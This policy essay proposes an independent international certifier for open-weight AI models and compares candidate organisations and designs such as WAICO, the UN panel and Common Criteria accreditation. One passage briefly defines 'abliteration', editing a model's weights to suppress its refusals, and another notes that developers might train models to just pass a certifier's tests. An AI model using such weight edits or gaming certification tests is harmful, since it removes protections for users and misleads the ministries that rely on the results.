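Fixing the publication date in advance would make political delay visible. CAISI's results on DeepSeek-R1 could stay inside the government for months partly because nobody outside knew when to expect them. If a certifier announced that it would publish on March 1 and nothing appeared, journalists and members could ask why. The certifier should hold back only details that would help someone carry out an attack, and it should still publish the verdict on time.

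### Knowledge and protection

A certifier that stays independent of the United States and China loses access to much of their expertise and may have nobody powerful to defend it. That expertise matters for tests of weapons knowledge and advanced hacking, but much less for tests of medical advice. The certifier could still ask both governments for test questions that aren't secret, run the tests itself and disclose who wrote the questions.

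The International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor China has joined, shows how vulnerable an international body's officials can be without protection. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges, arguing that it had no authority over citizens of non-member countries, including the United States and Israel. Sanctions like these can cut people off from American banks and online services. The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

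The court has kept working, but its officials have suffered serious personal hardship. A certifier would provoke governments less, since a report on drug doses doesn't threaten anyone with arrest. It could still anger a government by failing a leading company's model just before a large sale. The certifier's staff would need to know that it would cover their legal costs, and it should keep its money and records with providers in more than one country.

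Having a great power as a member does not reliably protect an organization from that power. The United States was a member and major funder of the OPCW when it forced out the organization's head, José Bustani, and it could withhold its contributions to WHO and WADA. A non-aligned certifier would give up American and Chinese support, but neither government could call a vote to remove its head or stop paying its staff. Both could still put pressure on its members, for example through tariffs, so the voting rules should make a result hard for a pressured minority to change.

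### Checks that outsiders could apply

An outsider can't see private phone calls or threats, but can check whether the certifier has published adverse findings on models from both countries. This check is useful only once the certifier has tested enough models. With the invented figures used earlier, an honest body passes 72.5% of candidates, so it would pass five models in a row from one country about 20% of the time. Five straight passes are therefore weak evidence of bias. An honest body would pass ten in a row only about 4% of the time, while a body that let through 60% of that country's unsound models would do so about 19% of the time.

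A long clean record could also mean that one country's models really were better. And a biased body could try to appear fair by failing an unimportant model from each country, so a better test of its independence is whether it has ever failed a popular model from a leading company.

WADA would pass this check but still lacks American trust. It won its case against Knighton, and it also appealed when swimming's governing body cleared Sun Yang, a Chinese Olympic champion, over a dispute in which his blood samples were destroyed. WADA won an eight-year ban in 2020, but a Swiss court annulled that decision because the chief arbitrator had posted insulting tweets about Chinese people. A new panel then imposed a ban of four years and three months. The check can therefore count against a body that never criticizes one side, but passing it won't persuade everyone.

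The experiment in Gujarat suggests another check. Outsiders could plot all the scores that the certifier publishes and see whether too many fall just within the passing limit. Suppose 20 models were each scored in ten languages, giving 200 scores, and the limit were 5% unsafe answers. If 40 scores fell between 4% and 5% but only three between 5% and 6%, developers might have trained their models to just pass, or laboratories might have adjusted the results. A university could find out which by downloading the same weights and repeating the tests with the certifier's retired questions.

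## Existing candidates and proposed designs

No organization free of both American and Chinese control tests open models and decides whether they pass. Four organizations could help: the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, the UN's scientific panel on AI, an international network of government testing bodies, and an alliance that vets open software. A group of governments has asked UN members to explore creating a new institution. Researchers and one prominent executive have proposed ways to build one.

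### WAICO

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, and three days later the foreign ministry said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. China was then still working to get the organization running.

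China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that will promote "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. It operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its priority is to help developing countries use AI through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It also plans to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage shared open-source projects, according to Xinhua. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, adds harmonizing technical standards to this list. None of these accounts mentions testing or certifying models.

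WAICO could take up testing later, since harmonized standards would give it something to test against. But China proposed and hosts the organization, and WAICO would have a conflict of interest even if Beijing never interfered. If it introduces ministries to AI suppliers, many of those suppliers will be Chinese, and WAICO would find it awkward to fail their models. It has also promised not to put unnecessary constraints on its members' AI development.

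WAICO could still help a separate certifier by training testers and passing results on to dozens of governments. Its members are free to work with other organizations, so Brazil or Indonesia could belong to both.

### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They summarize existing research in an annual report meant to inform policy without recommending any. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others. Its first two sessions are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body has a laboratory or the power to approve a model.

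The Assembly created both without a vote, but the United States demanded one in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed and China and most American allies in favor. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. If a panel that only summarizes research provokes this reaction, a UN agency that refused to certify American models would provoke a stronger one.

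The United States can't veto a decision of the General Assembly, but it is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget and China for 20%, so a certifier funded from that budget would depend on the two governments for over 40% of its income. The panel could take a more modest role, such as reviewing the certifier's methods each year. Its members come from many countries and would have no stake in whether a particular model passed.

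### The international network of testing bodies

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has the most relevant experience. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members have tested models together and published guidance on improving joint testing.

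The network has no treaty or joint laboratory, and its members pay for their own work. It has never set a pass mark. Because the United States is a member and China isn't, a Chinese developer could reasonably object to a verdict from the network as a whole. A certifier could instead use the network's methods and some of its members' laboratories. Singapore, Japan and Kenya have worked together on tests in languages a certifier would need to cover.

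### The Digital Public Goods Alliance

The Digital Public Goods Alliance is the only one of the four that already judges open products against a written standard and publishes a list of those that meet it. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT founded it in 2019 to help countries find open software, data and AI systems that serve the UN's development goals. The standard has nine requirements, including ones on licensing, ownership, documentation, privacy and preventing harm. A product must pass a review each year to stay on the list.

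Reviewers mostly check documents that the applicant supplies, so a ministry can learn from the list that it may legally use and adapt a product, but not how often a model recommends a dangerous dose. The alliance also expects AI systems to have openly licensed training data, which would exclude most of the leading open-weight models. This rule is sensible for a public good, but a certifier that adopted it could certify few of the models that ministries are most likely to download.

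The alliance could link each AI system on its list to a behavior certificate. It has shown that a small organization can run a public register that neither great power controls, although it does this by reading documents, which costs much less than testing models.

### The Call and the Paris Declaration

In September 2026 Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On September 21 its signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, France and the United Kingdom were not among them. By mid-October more than 30 countries had signed, most of them European, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not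 a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy frontier models, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They also want countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation". Most ambitiously, they ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

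This is the clearest official support so far for something like a multilateral certifier, but agreeing to explore an institution doesn't commit anyone to fund it. The signatories were also mainly concerned with the most advanced models and the danger of losing control of them. An institution limited to those concerns might never test the smaller open models that clinics use.

On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. No Chinese company signed,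 and neither did Google, Meta or Amazon.

The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also recognized that the international network could help make results more comparable. A certifier could use all of this, especially if the repository included the conditions of each test. The developers acknowledged the risk from removing safeguards, including by "abliteration" (editing a model's weights to suppress its refusals), and added that efforts to address this risk should preserve the benefits of open-weight models.

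Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration has little force. The declaration's wording supports this criticism. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices and arrangements, so a company could sign without giving evaluators any new access. The declaration also sets no pass marks or penalties.

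| Agreement | Members or signatories | United States | China | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 countries by November 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Call | 20 countries and the European Commission on September 21; more than 30 countries by October | Not on the September list | Not on the September list | Yes |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | No, but American companies signed | No | No |

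Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and the Call. At WAICO's launch, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said the organization could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He signed the Call two months later. A certifier would need more members that have joined both, because one with only the Call's mostly European supporters would struggle to convince Chinese developers that it was fair. But Kazakhstan gave up very little by signing either text, and it would face a harder decision if a certifier failed a Chinese model that Kazakh ministries were using.

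### One agency or many laboratories

The simplest design is a single agency with its own staff, much like the certifier in the earlier budget estimates. One team would use the same methods for every model, and ministries would need to learn the name of only one certifier. The drawback is that a government seeking to influence the results would need to target only a single agency head, budget or host country.

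Komaitis prefers a network of national and regional institutes. He compares it to the internet, where separate organizations write technical standards, allocate addresses and coordinate names. After the Morris worm disrupted the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up many incident-response teams, and in 1990 some of the teams created a forum to share what they learned. Komaitis would connect AI institutes through common standards, secure ways to share information, and accreditation of each institute's competence. He points out that a researcher in Nairobi may notice problems with language or public services that someone in Silicon Valley would miss.

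The comparison is useful but incomplete. Internet operators follow common standards because they couldn't otherwise exchange data with each other, but a government loses nothing right away by ignoring another country's AI evaluation. A network of evaluators also might not produce a single verdict. If evaluators in London passed a model and those in Nairobi failed it, a ministry in Peru would have two careful reports but no certificate. The network would need rules for resolving such disagreements, and someone to apply them.

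### Certifying regulators instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries' regulation of AI rather than individual companies or models. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organization would check whether the government did this well enough. Members could ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export AI chips to those countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization's audits of how well governments oversee aviation safety are somewhat similar.

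This design has three advantages. Auditing a few dozen regulators takes less work than testing every important model. A regulator can legally compel a developer to hand over records that an international body could only request. The threat of losing trade gives governments a reason to cooperate.

However, it fits open-weight models badly. The important regulators would be those of the United States and China, and either could refuse an audit. If the organization certified both anyway, a ministry would again be relying on the developers' home governments. Trade restrictions would also be hard to enforce, because a company could download an uncertified model and build it into its software without telling anyone. Even a good regulator in Beijing or Washington would have little reason to test a model's answers in Kinyarwanda.

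### Accredited laboratories and the Common Criteria

Another option is for many laboratories to test models to the same standard and for every member to accept the results. Governments have used this approach since the late 1990s to certify the security of products such as firewalls and bank card chips, under a standard called the Common Criteria.

A manufacturer chooses and pays a laboratory that a national certification scheme has approved. The laboratory tests the product against a document listing its security features and the threats it should resist. The national scheme reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate, which about 30 countries recognize. Some of these countries also issue certificates. The members examine each other's schemes from time to time.

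The arrangement saves manufacturers from repeating the same evaluation in every country. It also has a strong source of demand, because the US government began in 2002 to require evaluated products for its national security systems. But its failures are relevant to AI:

- A certificate can cover conditions that users don't have. Windows 2000 earned one in 2002 against a set of requirements that assumed its users were not hostile. Many offices then connected it to the internet.
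- Many evaluations can miss the same fault. In 2024 the French company NinjaLab showed how someone with physical access to certain Infineon security chips could extract their secret keys. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.
- Trust has limits even among allies. Since 2014, members have had to recognize each other's certificates only at the lower levels of scrutiny or when the product meets a jointly written set of requirements. European governments have had a separate arrangement for more demanding evaluations.

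China isn't a member, although it has adopted a national version of the same standard. Countries can therefore agree on a technical standard without trusting each other's laboratories, and a certifier of AI models would need to earn that trust separately.

A multilateral body could start with the existing accreditation system for laboratories. Accreditors in over 100 countries, including the United States and China, recognize each other's work under an international arrangement. They judge laboratories mainly against ISO/IEC 17025, a standard that covers areas such as staff competence, test methods, records and the uncertainty of results. Laboratories also take part in comparisons in which several test the same item.

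A comparison of AI testing laboratories could use a model with known faults. Suppose the organizers trained a model to give unsafe answers to 5% of medical questions in Swahili, and experts confirmed the rate. With 1,000 independent questions, a competent laboratory should usually report a rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. A laboratory that reported 1% would probably have a bad grader or poor translators, and shouldn't test models in Swahili until it had fixed the problem. It might still be good enough to test them in French, so accreditation should be separate for each language and type of test.

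Most of this design would suit a non-aligned certifier, but the manufacturer shouldn't choose the laboratory, for the reasons the Gujarat experiment showed. A small central office could write the standard with the members, assign laboratories at random, pay them and issue the certificate. The office would still be open to political pressure, but a government would find it harder to change results that laboratories in several countries already held.

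### Checks in chips and a US-led body

Gomes proposes regional authorities that would rely partly on checks built into AI chips. These authorities could know their region's languages and health systems, and neighboring countries could share the cost. In principle, a chip could confirm that a hosting company was running the exact weights an authority had approved, which would help detect hosts that substitute a cheaper model.

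The chips would not show whether the approved model gave safe advice, so the authorities would still need ordinary tests. They would also depend on American hardware and export rules. People could avoid the checks by using existing chips, which would remain in service for years, or by running small models on ordinary computers. A regional authority would do better to start with behavior tests and add chip checks if they become available.

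The main rival to a non-aligned body may be a US-led one, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in 2026. Its advantages over a non-aligned body could include classified knowledge of weapons, a secure supply of chips, and easier access to the leading American developers. It could also build on CAISI's existing tests. Its results for advanced hacking or biology might well be the best available.

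But other countries would have the same reasons to doubt its judgments of Chinese models as they have to doubt CAISI's. It could also be lenient toward American models without outsiders being able to tell. If China responded with its own certifier, a ministry might have one certificate from each side and no way to decide between them. A non-aligned body could then help by checking the points on which the two sides disagreed, even if it tested only a few models.

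A US-led body could also prevent a non-aligned one from getting started. If American developers and allied governments considered the US-led body's certificate sufficient, they would have less reason to support a second body. The two could reduce this conflict by dividing the work. The non-aligned body could accept American test results on weapons, credited to the laboratory that produced them, and run its own tests of medical advice and languages.

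The table gives the most likely arrangement for each design.

| Design | Who tests | Who pays | Who can block it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency | Its own staff | Member governments | A large contributor or the host country | One government puts pressure on the head or the budget |
| Certified regulators (Trager and colleagues) | National regulators, which the international body audits | Governments | The developer's home government | The United States or China refuses an audit |
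| Network of institutes (Komaitis) | National and regional institutes | Each institute's own funders | Each government, over its own institute | Institutes disagree and nobody gives a verdict |
| Accredited laboratories | Independent and public laboratories | Members and developers, through a central fund | Members that refuse to recognize a result | Laboratories share a blind spot, or the standard is too narrow |
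| Regional authorities with chip checks (Gomes) | Regional authorities | Governments in each region | Chip makers and governments that control exports | The chips confirm which model is running, but the model is unsafe |
| US-led body (Hassabis) | American and perhaps allied testers | The US government, companies or both | The US government | Other countries don't believe its verdicts on Chinese models |

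### Who might require the certificate

Health and education ministries are the most likely first users of the certificate, which they could ask for in their contracts for hosting and support. A few large ministries would probably have more influence than many small ones. If Indonesia and Brazil both asked for the certificate in their health contracts, suppliers would have reason to choose certified models for other customers too.

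Development banks could extend this to governments with little AI expertise. A bank that lends money for a national health information system could require that any model giving medical advice have a current certificate. The borrower would probably accept a requirement that applied to every bidder and didn't delay the project. The banks' owners might be harder to persuade. The United States has about 16% of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm, and China has about 26% in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Neither can decide ordinary lending rules alone, but both have a lot of influence. It might be easier to start with regional banks in Africa and Latin America.

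Websites that distribute models could show the certificate to people who have never heard of the certifier. Hugging Face, the largest of these sites and a signatory of the Paris Declaration, already displays hashes for large model files. It could compare them with the certifier's list and show a notice when one matched, or a warning if the certifier had withdrawn the certificate. This would cost very little and wouldn't stop anyone from downloading an uncertified model. Companies that host models could display the certificate too, but only if their own service had passed.

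Regulators would probably treat a certificate as evidence rather than as a replacement for their own approval. A medical device regulator, for example, must judge the finished product, including its instructions and intended patients. If the product used a certified model, the manufacturer could submit the certifier's results and focus more of its own testing on what it had changed. Insurers could also consider a certificate when they price a hospital's coverage against claims from bad AI advice, but only after they had enough claims data to see whether certified models led to fewer claims.

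The certifier should start once it has one or two ministries with real projects, a lender willing to try the requirement, and a download site that will show the result, rather than wait for all these users to commit. With none of them, its certification could end up like the ITU's mark, which never got past the proposal stage.

### What developers would gain

Chinese developers have the clearer reason to take part. They make many of the best open models, but some foreign buyers distrust them, and several governments have restricted the use of DeepSeek on official devices. A certificate from a body with Japanese and European members could persuade some buyers that a downloaded Chinese model is safe for a particular use. It wouldn't address concerns about sending data to servers in China, because it would cover only the model's weights, not the developer's own service.

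A Chinese company would also face risks at home from its model's published answers to political questions and from sharing training records that Beijing wanted to keep private. It would be more likely to cooperate if it could seek a safety certificate that covered only tests of the released weights.

American developers of open models could gain customers who want an alternative to both Chinese models and hosted American ones. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June gave ministries a reason to prefer models they can download, and a certificate would help them choose one. Companies that sell only closed models have less to gain, and they might worry that a non-aligned body would show that a free model was good enough for work their customers now pay for.

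A simple calculation shows why some developers would stay away if certification were entirely voluntary. Suppose a pass brings a developer $5 million in extra business, a published failure costs it $10 million, and taking part costs $250,000. If the model has a 70% chance of passing, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.25 = 0.25.

A developer with a 60% chance of passing should expect to lose $1.25 million, so it wouldn't apply. These figures are invented, but real developers are also least likely to submit the models that most need testing.

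The certifier can avoid much of this problem because it doesn't need permission to test open weights. It could announce that it would test the most widely used models whether or not their developers cooperated. A developer that stayed away would save only the cost of taking part and would lose the chance to correct errors in the test setup or fix a fault before its next release. Most developers would do better to cooperate, as long as buyers paid attention to the results.
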